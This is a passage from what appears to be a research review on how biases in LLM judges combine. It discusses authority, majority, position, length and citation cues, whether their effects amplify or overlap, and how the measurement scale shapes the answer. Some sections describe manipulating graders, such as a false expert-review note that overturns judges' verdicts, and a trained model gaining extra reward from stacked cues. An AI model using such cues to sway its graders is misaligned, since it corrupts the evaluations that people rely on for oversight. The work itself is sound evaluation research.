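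The bigger limitation is that only one judge, Qwen, scored the pairs, and judges respond differently even to single cues. GPT-4o lowered its average score by 0.03 for the authority cue and by 0.14 for the majority cue. GPT-4o mini lowered its score for authority on all six benchmarks. On Qwen, authority and majority have one of the largest positive interactions in the table. If they amplified each other on GPT-4o, the interaction would presumably be negative, with both cues together lowering a solution's score by more than 0.17. Nobody has published GPT-4o's score with both cues present, which would settle this.

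Larger and more recent studies also leave open whether biases amplify one another. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven cues, including authority and verbosity, on seven judges. It used 63,000 altered answers made from 4,500 questions, but each altered answer had only one cue.

### Two different cues or more of the same

Even if the interactions are real, they may not show that one bias amplifies another. A solution with two cues also has two inserted sentences instead of one. Perhaps a single irrelevant endorsement barely changes the judge's score but two raise it noticeably, whatever they are about. In that case, a second authority sentence might have raised the score as much as a consistency sentence did, and the same interaction would appear without a second bias.

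Hwang and colleagues did not test a repeated cue, although they had written five versions of each one and could have put two authority sentences in the same solution. With those scores, one could calculate

s(authority + consistency) − ½[s(authority twice) + s(consistency twice)].

All three scores are for solutions with two inserted sentences, so the amount of persuasion is roughly the same. A positive result would mean that combining different biases has an effect of its own. If the result were zero, two different cues would have no more effect than two of the same kind.

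The difference matters for correcting scores. If repetition explains the extra increase, a correction must account for how the effect grows with the number of persuasive sentences, but it doesn't need a separate term for every pair of biases. The difference matters less for a model in training, because the model can gain the extra reward either way.

The ten pairs hint that having two persuasive sentences may matter more than which two they are. Reciprocity and consistency have the largest separate effects of any pair in the table, yet their joint effect ranks ninth. Majority and identity have much weaker separate effects, but their joint effect ranks fourth. However, selecting the top ten pairs would produce the same pattern, because two weak cues can only reach the top ten if their interaction is large.

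The closest thing to a repeated-cue control comes from research on persuasion between models. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model sent another a message arguing for a different answer to a question. The message alone persuaded the second model 46.3% of the time, and including the first model's reasoning raised the rate to 65.8%. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with text of the same length. Meaningless padding gave 62.3%, and repeating one concluding sentence gave 70.9%, the highest rate.

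So repetition can have a large effect without a second kind of cue, and most of its effect here seems to come from length alone. But these models were choosing answers rather than grading them, and the repeated text was as long as an entire chain of reasoning, while each cue in the mathematics solutions was one sentence.

Length alone probably doesn't explain the effect of such short insertions. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that can run code and inspect files to check an AI agent's work. A single false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work overturned up to 40% of the verdicts these judges would otherwise have got right. In a more detailed test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a note and then marked which types of error failed attempts contained. The notes varied in source, confidence and whether they asserted anything. Notes that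 named a source without asserting anything had about the same effect as a placebo note of equal length, while notes that asserted an error had a much larger effect.

One result from the same experiment looks like amplification. Naming a source seems to do almost nothing on its own, but assertions had the most influence when the note attributed them to a domain expert. The interaction formula gives a positive result because the expert's name adds more to a note with an assertion than to one without. But an expert's name can hardly lend weight to a claim that isn't there, so the name and the assertion are better understood as two parts of one authority cue than as two biases amplifying each other. Some of the sentences in the mathematics study may be related in a similar way. A judge might read an expert's approval and the approval of most people as two reports of the same fact, that others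 have checked the solution and found it correct.

### Amplification by the grading set-up

Researchers also speak of amplification when something other than a second cue strengthens a bias. In *Curse of Knowledge*, for example, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a judge has a reference answer to compare with. They had a model rewrite the worse answer in each of 1,056 pairs, exaggerating features likely to attract a judge that relies on the reference. The rewriting was meant to preserve the meaning. Six judges then scored the original and rewritten answers, with and without the reference, in a complete 2×2 design.

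The rewriting cut DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points without the reference (from 69.2% to 59.7%) and by 15.9 points with it (from 74.0% to 58.1%). The reference helped the judge on ordinary answers but slightly hurt it on the rewritten ones. For all six judges, the loss was 3.1 to 6.4 points larger with the reference.

That is a clear interaction, with the same form as one between two cues. But a reference answer doesn't count as a cue, because it is useful information. The result is also less surprising than it looks, because the rewriting model worked from the same reference that the judges later used.

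The type of task can have a similar effect. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that irrelevant labels, such as an author's age or education, generally swayed judges more on creative writing than on explanations of factual questions. When Hwang and colleagues asked Qwen to reason before scoring, the cues tended to raise its scores even more, because its reasoning often included the persuasive language.

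A bias can also grow as several models discuss a verdict. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two answers and a critic, which was encouraged to disagree, respond to the verdict. The judge could then revise its verdict, and the exchange continued for three rounds. Ma and colleagues tested four biases, one at a time: position, verbosity, a claimed majority opinion, and the effect of having the judge solve the problem first. For each bias they measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when they altered the prompt.

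Consistency dropped sharply after the first round of debate and then mostly levelled off. Before DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, 82.1% of its verdicts stayed the same when the two answers were swapped, compared with 71.5% after one round and 71.7% after three. For padding, the figures were 74.6%, 68.7% and 70.4%. When a "meta-judge" instead read the verdicts of several judges and then decided, consistency stayed close to that of a single judge.

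Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. In their case, repeated discussion amplifies one bias, which leaves open whether a padded answer would gain more than an unpadded one from being shown first. *CARE* (2026) uses similar language when it warns that biases can "compound in complex ways" when evaluators pool the scores of many LLMs.

Part of the drop in consistency may be noise rather than bias. A critic that looks for reasons to disagree could make verdicts less stable, so that more of them would change even if the same debate ran twice with the same prompt. The consistency measure counts every changed verdict, whatever the cause. Consistency fell from 88.3% to 75.8% after one round even on the test where DeepSeek-V3 solves the problem first, which gives neither answer an obvious advantage.

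There is also some evidence that critics pass on their own bias. Ma and colleagues tried a critic they had modified internally so that the order of the answers could not affect it. After one round with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answers were swapped was 81.7%, compared with 79.3% without a debate and 66.7% after debating a copy of itself. The modified critic was also a different model, an older Qwen, so its lack of position bias may not account for the whole difference.

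## The case that biases overlap, cancel or give way

If a judge reads two endorsements as the same fact, they might amplify each other, or the second might just as well earn less credit than the first. The joint effect of two cues can be smaller than expected for three reasons. Both cues may create the same impression, so the second adds little. One cue may matter only when nothing else separates the answers, so it gives way to any stronger cue. Or the cues may push in opposite directions, which makes the total small even though each has its full effect. This last case is addition, which can also explain much of the evidence for the other two.

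### Cues that create the same impression

If length and detail both make an answer seem thorough, an answer that is already detailed should gain little from extra words.

The most relevant evidence comes from judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the name of a park. One answer correctly states that the name isn't visible, and the other invents a name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, asked the question directly, answered that the image doesn't show one. Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. A fuller answer is often a better one, but favoring informativeness becomes a bias when it outweighs correctness.

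To measure the bias toward more informative answers, they had GPT-4o read the question and both answers without the image and pick the more informative answer. The bias is the judge's accuracy on pairs where humans preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the less informative one. For GPT-4o as the judge, that was 85.3% minus 26.3%, or 59.0 percentage points. They measured length bias the same way, using the longer answer in place of the more informative one.

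To remove the difference in length, they then had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordiness but no new information. They kept only the pairs whose answers ended up within five words of each other in length. The table shows the results on the larger of their two benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Judge | Length bias | Informativeness bias | Informativeness bias at equal length |
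|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.9 | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 26.7 | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.9 | 40.6 | 33.7 |

Equalizing length removed between a sixth and a quarter of the informativeness bias in these judges, and about two fifths in a fourth judge, LLaVA-1.6-34B. To reduce informativeness bias, Zou and colleagues had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrected versions into one reference and compare the original answers with it. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell by 14.2 points, and its length bias also fell, by 12.6. Gemini's length bias, which was small to begin with, barely changed.

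The measures of length and informativeness clearly overlap, but their effects may not. More informative answers are usually longer, so the measured effect of informativeness includes some of the effect of length, as LMSYS's list coefficient did. Equalizing the lengths removes that part, whether or not the two effects interact.

Zou and colleagues go further and call informativeness bias the root cause of length bias. Testing that claim would require the opposite experiment, equalizing informativeness to see whether length bias disappears. Testing whether the two biases are redundant would require a crossed design, with terse and wordy versions of both a detailed answer and a bare one. If the extra words raised the score less for the detailed answer than for the bare one, the effects themselves would overlap.

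The judges tested in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* did not reward citations just for making an answer longer. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source labels and similar material to one of two answers with the same content, and also tested source names, evidence text and extra length separately. With ties allowed, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 85.8% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Full citations and source names alone had the strongest effects, which extra length could not explain. Length and citations seem like another pair of features that could both suggest thoroughness, but this result removes one reason to expect the two biases to overlap.

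Even a negative interaction in a crossed experiment might not show that two biases are redundant, because the scores may already be near the top of the scale. If a plain answer scores 4.6 out of 5 and padding raises it to 4.9, a citation can add at most 0.1, however much it would add to a weaker answer. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) describes a version of this problem for comparisons. It converts five verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better", into numbers from +2 to −2 and splits them into a preference for an answer and a preference for a slot. The paper warns that this additive model can be distorted near the ends of the scale.

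The mathematics scores from Hwang and colleagues may show a trace of this. The interaction between authority and consistency was +0.20 on the benchmark with the lowest average score without cues (3.02) and +0.04 on the one with the highest (3.70), and it fell fairly steadily in between. Even an average of 3.70 out of 5 can include many solutions that already have full marks. Six benchmarks are too few to be confident about the pattern, which could also reflect differences between the questions.

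If favourable cues overlap because scores have little room left to rise, any two should overlap, including unrelated ones such as length and position. A shared impression should instead produce overlap mainly between related cues, even in the middle of the scale. Testing a related and an unrelated pair of cues on the same answers would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Position as a tie-breaker

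A judge may rely on the order of the answers mainly when it can't otherwise choose between them. If so, anything that makes one answer look better would weaken position bias, whether or not that answer is better.

The largest study of this is *Judging the Judges* by Shi, Ma and colleagues, which has the same title as the 2026 work on expanded answers. In its latest version, 15 judges made over 150,000 evaluations on 22 tasks, eight from a general benchmark (MT-Bench) and 14 from one on software design (DevBench). The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which a judge reached the same verdict both times, and it ranged from 0.57 to 0.82 on MT-Bench. Most judges gave nearly the same verdicts when an identical prompt was repeated, so chance explains little of the inconsistency.

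Consistency rose with the gap in quality between the answers, and on MT-Bench this held for every judge. Shi and colleagues also fitted a regression to both benchmarks and removed one factor at a time. Removing the quality gap increased the unexplained variation in consistency by 13%, and removing the identity of the judge increased it by 34%. Length dropped out of that model. In a second model, for how strongly a judge favoured one slot, removing length increased the unexplained variation by only 0.3%, compared with 4% for the quality gap.

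These models use the average length of the answers, not the difference between them, so the result suggests that judges are about as position-biased with long answers as with short ones. It doesn't rule out an interaction between length and position, because position may still matter less when one answer is longer than the other. Shi and colleagues list interactions between their factors as future work.

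The first version, from 2024, had nine judges and about 80,000 evaluations, and made the much bolder claim that verbosity bias and self-preference are essentially manifestations of position bias, driven by differences in answer quality. It found no clear pattern between position consistency and length, and argued from this that judges that seem to favour longer answers may really be favouring better ones.

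That doesn't follow, because a judge could choose the longer answer in both orders every time, making it perfectly consistent while still having an extreme preference for long answers. If the judge favoured longer answers because they were better, that would be a reason to doubt verbosity bias rather than to reclassify it as position bias. The latest version omits the claim and concludes only that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap and weakly on length.

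The result for the quality gap is also partly circular, because Shi and colleagues calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts. For two systems A and B, let w(A) and w(B) be the number of pairs that each wins in both orders, t the number of ties in both orders, i the number of inconsistent pairs and n the total. A's overall win rate counts ties and inconsistent pairs as half a win:

win rate of A = [w(A) + ½(t + i)] / n.

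The quality gap is the distance of this rate from one half, which simplifies to

gap = |w(A) − w(B)| / 2n.

Only consistent pairs contribute to w(A) and w(B), so the gap can be at most half the consistency in the same set of verdicts. For example, a gap of 0.4 is possible only if consistency is at least 0.8. Some of the upward trend therefore follows from the definition. But the definition still allows high consistency when the gap is small, because A and B could each consistently win half of the pairs.

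Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) avoid the circularity in *Audio Judge* by using human ratings. They had GPT-4o-Audio compare clips of synthetic English speech that people had rated for naturalness. The model's position bias grew as the gap between the human ratings narrowed. The link between position bias and how close the clips are therefore seems real, at least for this judge and task.

It may also explain why some estimates of position bias in fairly recent judges are much larger than those of Lukassen and colleagues, who used clearly better and worse answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries and could not call a tie. The share of pairs for which a judge picked the same slot in both orders ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). *BayesJudge* (2026), also on summaries,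 reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders for 794 pairs and the first slot for just one. Close summaries and forced choices would both give position more influence. But the judges also differ, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had almost no position bias on the same summaries as Haiku.

None of this requires an interaction. A fixed advantage for the first slot changes few verdicts when one answer is clearly better, as the coefficients for Claude Opus 4.8 showed, so any cue that widens the apparent gap between the answers will leave fewer verdicts changed. Position bias would give way only if its effect in log-odds also shrank, and counts of inconsistent verdicts can't show whether it does.

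Manakul and colleagues make a similar suggestion about verbosity. All the speech judges they tested preferred the longer of two responses that humans had rated as tied, and they argue that the bias mainly affects close pairs. This is an expectation rather than a finding, because they measured the bias only on tied pairs and did not compare them with unequal ones.

One result seems to contradict the idea that position breaks ties. When Zhao and colleagues showed judges two identical plain answers, the judges declared a tie in both orders. The order mattered only when one answer had citations. If position mattered most between equal answers, it should have had its largest effect on the identical ones.

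The option to declare a tie can explain this without an interaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first slot adds 0.2 to an answer's score, a citation adds 0.4, and the judge declares a tie unless one answer leads by more than 0.5. Two identical answers tie in either order because their scores differ by only 0.2. If one of them gains a citation, it leads by 0.6 and wins in the first slot, but leads by only 0.2 and ties in the second. The citation appears to create a position bias, although both effects are constant. When the judge must pick a winner, adding constant effects in this way makes position bias appear to shrink if a cue favors one answer.

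### Cues that pull in opposite directions

Two cues can also mask each other's effects by pushing the grader towards different answers, as elaboration and position did for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when the elaborated text came first.

In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, Lee (2026) separates two axes in how models decide disputes between people. The social authority axis covers a person's status, role and credibility, and the triage axis covers how urgently an injury needs attention. If authority favours one person and injury the other, a measure of the overall shift records only the sum of the two and may show no effect. The models were not grading text, so the study is evidence about graders only by analogy.

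Lee tested six models, with 200 runs for each condition. In the final experiment, a professor and a student each claimed that the other had struck first. One had a bruise and a medical report, while the other claimed a broken foot but had no documents. Lee then swapped their roles and recorded who received advice on protection.

When the student had the report, GPT-5.6 Terra gave protective advice to only the student in 130 runs and to both people in 63. When the professor had it, the model advised both in 196 runs and only the professor in three. Lee takes results like these as evidence that cues don't have fixed weights, because the same report led the model to advise only the student far more often than only the professor.

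Fixed weights can produce this pattern, though. Let r be the push towards whoever has the report and s the push towards the student. When the student has the report, the net push towards the student is r + s. When the professor has it, the net push towards the professor is r − s, which is zero if r = s. GPT's results fit that case.

The other models that responded to the swap also leaned in directions that r and s can account for, if the weights differ between models. Qwen3 235B advised only the student in 144 runs and, after the swap, only the professor in 44, as expected if r is larger than s. Llama 3.3 70B still leaned towards the student when the professor had the report, so its s would be larger than r. Claude Sonnet 5 sided with whoever had the report, more often when that was the professor, which suggests a slightly negative s.

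These opposite effects may add. The experiment can't rule out an interaction, because one person always had a report. The report also always came with the bruise, so r includes any effect of the type of injury.

An earlier experiment in the study does have all four combinations of two cues. After a disaster, the model must give the only sleeping bag to either Alex, who has a stiff hand, or Riley, whose ear is ringing. The occupation cue makes Alex a surgeon and Riley a nurse. The documentation cue gives Alex a medical report. The table shows in how many of the 200 runs the model gave Alex the sleeping bag. In the remaining runs, it chose Riley or sometimes refused to choose.

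| Model | Neither cue | Occupations only | Report only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 161 | 197 | 2 | 139 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 198 | 33 | 200 | 2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 38 | 193 | 50 | 196 |
| Qwen3 235B | 37 | 87 | 102 | 167 |

Lee tested whether the biases interact on the log-odds scale. The results for Grok, Qwen and GPT were consistent with addition. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose Alex in every run, so Lee could not estimate an interaction for it. Claude and Llama had significant interactions with opposite signs (+2.57 and −4.38, respectively).

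For Llama, the report made no visible difference without the occupations, but with them it reduced Alex's share from 33 of 200 runs to 2. The limit at 200 runs can't explain this, because the same reduction in log-odds would have taken Alex from 198 runs to about 167 without the occupations, and the actual figure was 200. The interaction is therefore real, but its size is uncertain because three of the four counts are close to 0 or 200.

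Claude's interaction comes mostly from changes in how often it refused to answer. It refused in 194 of 200 runs with only the report, but in 44 with the occupations added. Lee counted refusals as runs in which Alex didn't get the sleeping bag. Excluding them would have discarded 277 of Claude's 800 runs, left only six decisions in the report-only condition and reversed the sign of the interaction. Researchers testing graders face the same choice with ties, because a cue that changes how often a judge declares a tie also changes which comparisons remain if ties are excluded.

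## How the measuring scale can create or hide an interaction

Lee tested for interactions in log-odds, Hwang and colleagues published average scores, and most of the bias catalogues count changed verdicts. The effects of two cues can add on one of these scales and interact on another, so the claim that two biases add is meaningful only for a specified scale.

### Two equal biases in log-odds and in probability

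Suppose padding and a citation each raise an answer's log-odds of winning by 1, whether or not the other is present, so the two biases add in log-odds. The table converts the log-odds x into probabilities with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) for three answers that start from different log-odds.

| Log-odds without cues | Neither cue | One cue | Both cues | I in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
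| −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | +0.08 |

In a close comparison (the first row), the first cue adds 23 percentage points and the second adds only 15, so the biases seem to overlap. For a weak answer (the last row), the first cue adds 7 points and the second adds 15, so the same biases seem to amplify each other.

This happens because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is steepest at 50%. A small step in log-odds changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times the step, which is 0.25 per unit at even odds and 0.05 per unit for the weak answer. As cues lift a weak answer, each equal step therefore raises its probability by more than the last until it reaches 50%, and by less after that. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on a statistical model from another field, calls this a "mechanical" interaction, as opposed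 to a "conceptual" one that is present in the underlying preferences.

The choice of scale matters for any test that attaches cues to the worse answer, as bias catalogues often do. Because that answer starts with a low chance of winning, researchers who add a second cue and measure win rates could find amplification even if the judge's biases simply add. If they put both cues on the better answer, they would find overlap in the same judge.

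The curve doesn't explain the amplification in Hwang and colleagues' scores for wrong mathematics solutions, though. Those scores averaged 3.51 out of 5, above the middle of the scale, where the curve should produce overlap. If the scores for authority and consistency are treated as fractions of 5 and converted to log-odds, the joint effect is still about twice the sum of the separate ones.

The curve explains why position bias looks largest near ties. With a first-slot advantage of 1 unit, swapping two equally good answers changes each one's chance of winning by 46 percentage points, but if one answer is better by 3 units, the change is only 10 points.

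### Thresholds, rounding and ceilings

Counts of changed verdicts are a cruder scale than probabilities, and they can suggest an interaction even when the effects on the judge's scores add. Suppose a judge with no randomness scores the worse answer 0.5 points below the better one, and adding padding or a citation to the worse answer raises its score by 0.3 points each. Neither cue changes the verdict alone, but both together do, which looks like extreme amplification. If the worse answer trails by only 0.2 points, either cue changes the verdict and adding the other has no further effect, which looks like complete overlap.

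Lukassen and colleagues could measure changes that such counts miss, because they also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In most of their tests taken together, a cue reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and a citation on the better answer were exceptions, since they reversed even confident verdicts. On 19% to 24% of prompts, a claimed majority, an emotional tone, a citation and a swap of the answers each moved the typical model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict, about as often as they changed it.

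A grader's accuracy also limits how often its verdicts can change. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions, rotating the options through every position. If a model gives the right answer a share A of the time and each question has K options, its choice can change on at most a share K(1 − A) of the questions. By the same arithmetic, a judge that is right 95% of the time over both orders of two answers can change its verdict on at most 10% of pairs, however strongly it prefers the first slot in log-odds.

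They also show that one common bias score equals how often the choice changes multiplied by how unevenly those changes fall across the letters A, B, C and so on. Choices changed mostly on questions where the two leading options were close. So a cue that only settles close questions would lower the bias score, even if the remaining changes leaned towards A as much as before.

A pass mark has the same effect as a verdict, and counting passes instead of points can change which model appears more biased. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes showing them a random low score that an earlier grader had supposedly given. Seeing the low score reduced Llama-3.2-3B's average score by 0.25 points and Gemma-2-9B's by only 0.07. But with a pass mark of 4.0, Llama's pass rate fell by 3.1 percentage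 points and Gemma's by 5.7, presumably because more of Gemma's scores were close to the pass mark.

The grading format can even affect the direction of a bias. *Jagged Judges* (2026) challenged graders' verdicts on questions such as whether a text was safe. After a single challenge, graders with a two-way choice changed their verdict three to four times as often as graders with a graded scale. Changes on the two-way choice leaned towards strict verdicts such as "unsafe", while those on the graded scale leaned towards lenient ones.

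Whole-number scores have several thresholds instead of one. If the judge's internal assessment of a text is 3.2 and each cue adds 0.2, the rounded scores with neither cue, the first, the second and both are 3, 3, 3 and 4, so I is +1. If the assessment starts at 3.4, the scores are 3, 4, 4 and 4, so I is −1. These errors cancel over many texts if the assessments are evenly spread, but not if they cluster just below a rounding point.

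One remedy is to use the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score. *TrustJudge* (2025) replaces the single most likely score with the average of all scores, weighted by their probabilities. A judge that puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4 then gives 3.4 instead of 3. A scale with more grades should help too. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) treats a judge's scores as a coarse approximation of a continuous distribution, and the approximation improves as the number of grades grows.

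With either remedy, judges still can't score above the top of the scale or below the bottom. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the range, while two Qwen3 models gave scores mostly near 10. A favourable cue could raise the GPT-OSS scores, but the Qwen3 scores would have very little room to rise.

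At the bottom of the scale, the lowest mark limits how far penalties can reduce a score. For example, a plain answer might get 1.5 on a scale whose lowest mark is 1. If padding lowers the mark by 0.4 and a citation lowers it by 0.3, an answer with both should get 0.8 but gets 1. The measured interaction is 1 − 1.1 − 1.2 + 1.5 = +0.2, although the underlying penalties add.

Compression can also start well before the ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM graders avoided extreme marks and squeezed their scores towards the middle. A researcher who checks only for scores of 1 or 10 would miss this. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* found that differently worded prompts changed the GPT-OSS judges' score scales but left their rankings of the solutions much the same (correlations above 0.9). An interaction measured in points could therefore change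 with the prompt even when the rankings barely change.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Psychologists had this problem long before there were LLM judges. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) considered memory experiments that measure how often people recall something correctly, but test a theory about the quality of the information they have stored. He drew four possible curves relating recall to stored information. An interaction in recall was also an interaction in stored information with two of the curves, but it disappeared with the third and reversed with the fourth.

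Statisticians call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects add. Loftus argued that if researchers know only that better information leads to more recall, they can interpret only crossover interactions, in which the order of the results for one factor depends on the other factor. Here are invented scores for a removable interaction and a crossover.

| Case | Neither | Padded only | Cited only | Both | I |
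|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | +1 |
| Crossover | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.2 | −0.8 |

In the removable case, padding doubles the score and a citation multiplies it by 1.5, with or without the other cue. Taking logarithms of the scores turns the multiplication into addition, so the interaction becomes zero. In the crossover case, a citation raises the plain answer's score by 0.4 and lowers the padded answer's by 0.4. Any scale that keeps the scores in the same order keeps the first effect positive and the second negative, so the two can never be equal and the interaction remains.

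The order of the four scores shows whether a change of scale can remove the interaction. Some change can if the plain answer and the answer with both cues have the highest and lowest scores, or the two middle scores. If the scores are in any other order and there are no ties, no change of scale can remove it.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) extend the warning to main effects in *Buy three but get only two*. They argue that the smallest of the three effects in a 2×2 design (two main effects and the interaction) is always uninterpretable. In the crossover row, the smallest effect is the citation's main effect, which averages out to zero.

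In real data, an effect may be too close to zero for its sign to be clear. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such cases "borderline nonremovable". Lee's sleeping-bag experiment has one in its Llama results, where the medical report raised Alex's count by two runs without the occupations and lowered it by 31 with them. That is formally a crossover, but a difference of two runs can't establish that the first effect was positive. Claude's interaction is plainly removable, because the report lowered Alex's count with and without the occupations, and the occupations raised it with and without the report.

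A change of scale could also remove all ten of Hwang and colleagues' average interactions, because the plain solution always has the lowest average and the solution with both cues the highest. But the scale would have to be odd. For authority and consistency, it would have to treat the step from 3.51 to 3.56 as equal to the step from 3.59 to 3.76. Rounding might produce a scale like that if the judge's assessments cluster, but a smooth curve is unlikely to.

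Most interactions in other fields also depend on the scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant 2×2 interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and found only four that clearly could not be removed by changing the scale. Even so, accepting only crossovers would be too strict. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) warn that doing so could mean overlooking interesting and important interactions.

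In their lung cancer example, the risk compared with people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos was 21.7 times as high for people who only smoked, 10.2 times as high for people only exposed to asbestos and 43.1 times as high for people with both exposures. Adding the excess risks predicts 30.9 for both, so the two causes seem to amplify each other slightly, although the difference was not statistically significant. Multiplying the risks predicts about 221, so the causes seem to overlap a great deal. The researchers who collected the data wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. The additive scale was relevant because the answer depends on how many extra cases smoking causes among these workers.

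### Choosing a scale by its use

The win rate is the natural scale for a leaderboard, because what matters there is how many comparisons the cues change. With a pass mark, the equivalent would be the pass rate. The statistical model behind the leaderboard can still work in log-odds. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a Bradley–Terry model with bias terms rather than average win rates. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) correct for position, length and model family in log-odds, then report the probability that one model beats another.

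For training, the relevant scale is the reward the training algorithm receives. A common method maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The optimal model multiplies the original frequency of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this exponential weight to work out which behaviours training makes more common.

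Suppose that β is 1 and each of two cues adds 1 unit of reward. Training then multiplies the frequency of an answer with one cue, relative to a plain answer, by 2.7, and that of an answer with both cues by 7.4. Rewards that add therefore have effects that multiply in the trained model's output. If the reward model also had an interaction of +0.5 between the cues, the factor of 7.4 would become 12.2.

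The units of reward are arbitrary, but changing them can't create an interaction, because multiplying every reward by the same number multiplies the interaction by that number too. A curved transformation can create one. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) passes the difference between an answer's reward and a reference reward through the logistic curve, which turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. If the plain answer's reward equals the reference and each cue adds 1 to the reward, the rewards used in training are 0.50 with no cue, 0.73 with either cue and 0.88 with both, as in the first row of the probability table. The cues therefore overlap in training even though they add in the original reward model.

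For some purposes, only the order of the rewards matters. Best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, picks the same answer under any scale that preserves the order. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward with the same order as the true one is enough for training to improve on the starting model. This result doesn't apply when biases are large enough to rank a padded answer above a better one. How much training changes the model also depends on the distances between rewards, as the exponential formula shows.

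### The case against log-odds as the true scale

Theoretical work usually uses log-odds, because they have no ceiling or floor and a constant preference shifts them by the same amount from any starting point. But it would be circular to choose log-odds because biases add on that scale and then treat the result as evidence that biases add. Berrington de González and Cox consider additivity helpful but put interpretability first, and they mention alternatives to the logistic curve that also work for yes-or-no outcomes.

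The probit scale, for example, is based on the normal distribution. Suppose that two cues each add 1 unit on this scale to an answer with an even chance of winning. The probability of winning is then 0.50 with neither cue, 0.84 with either one and 0.98 with both. In log-odds, these are 0, 1.67 and 3.76, which gives an interaction of +0.42. The logistic and probit curves have nearly the same shape in the middle, so ordinary data would rarely show which of them, if either, describes a judge.

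Log-odds also become unstable when a judge almost always gives the same verdict. In 200 runs, going from 198 to 199 wins changes the log-odds by about 0.7, while going from 100 to 101 changes them by 0.02. At 200 wins out of 200, the observed log-odds are infinite, and any estimate depends on how the researcher adjusts the counts.

Evaluators often show a judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the results to remove position bias. Liu and colleagues show that averaging also shrinks the judge's apparent response to quality, measured in log-odds. When the answers are nearly equal in quality, the response is multiplied by about 1 − D², where D is the probability of choosing the first answer minus the probability of choosing the second when the two are equally good. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and only about 36% of the response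 remains.

The formula was checked on 15 real judges by estimating each one's response with and without a position term. The observed and predicted shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. Averaging over both orders left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of its response.

The same averaging can create an interaction between two other biases. Suppose the judge with a 90% preference for the first slot compares two equally good answers, and two cues are worth exactly 1 unit of log-odds each. After averaging the win probabilities over both orders, one cue appears to be worth 0.39 units and both together 0.93, so I is about +0.15, even though it is zero within each order. Including a position term in the statistical model avoids this error. But the quality gap between the two answers also varies across questions, and pooling questions can distort log-odds in the same way, so an overall win rate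 can show an interaction that is absent from every comparison.

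## What crossed experiments show and what a decisive one needs

To test for an interaction on any scale, researchers need scores for texts that combine the cues. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to cross padding, position, authority and self-preference in the same graders. The closest studies cross two factors, and usually only one of them is a cue.

### Authorship and authorship labels

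The closest thing to a 2×2 test with a reported interaction is the second experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten judges gave marks from 1 to 7 to sets of story ingredients, such as events and settings. Either the judge or another model had picked each set, and the prompt attributed it, truthfully or falsely, to the judge or to "another language model". The average marks were:

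| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picked the set | 4.92 | 4.50 |
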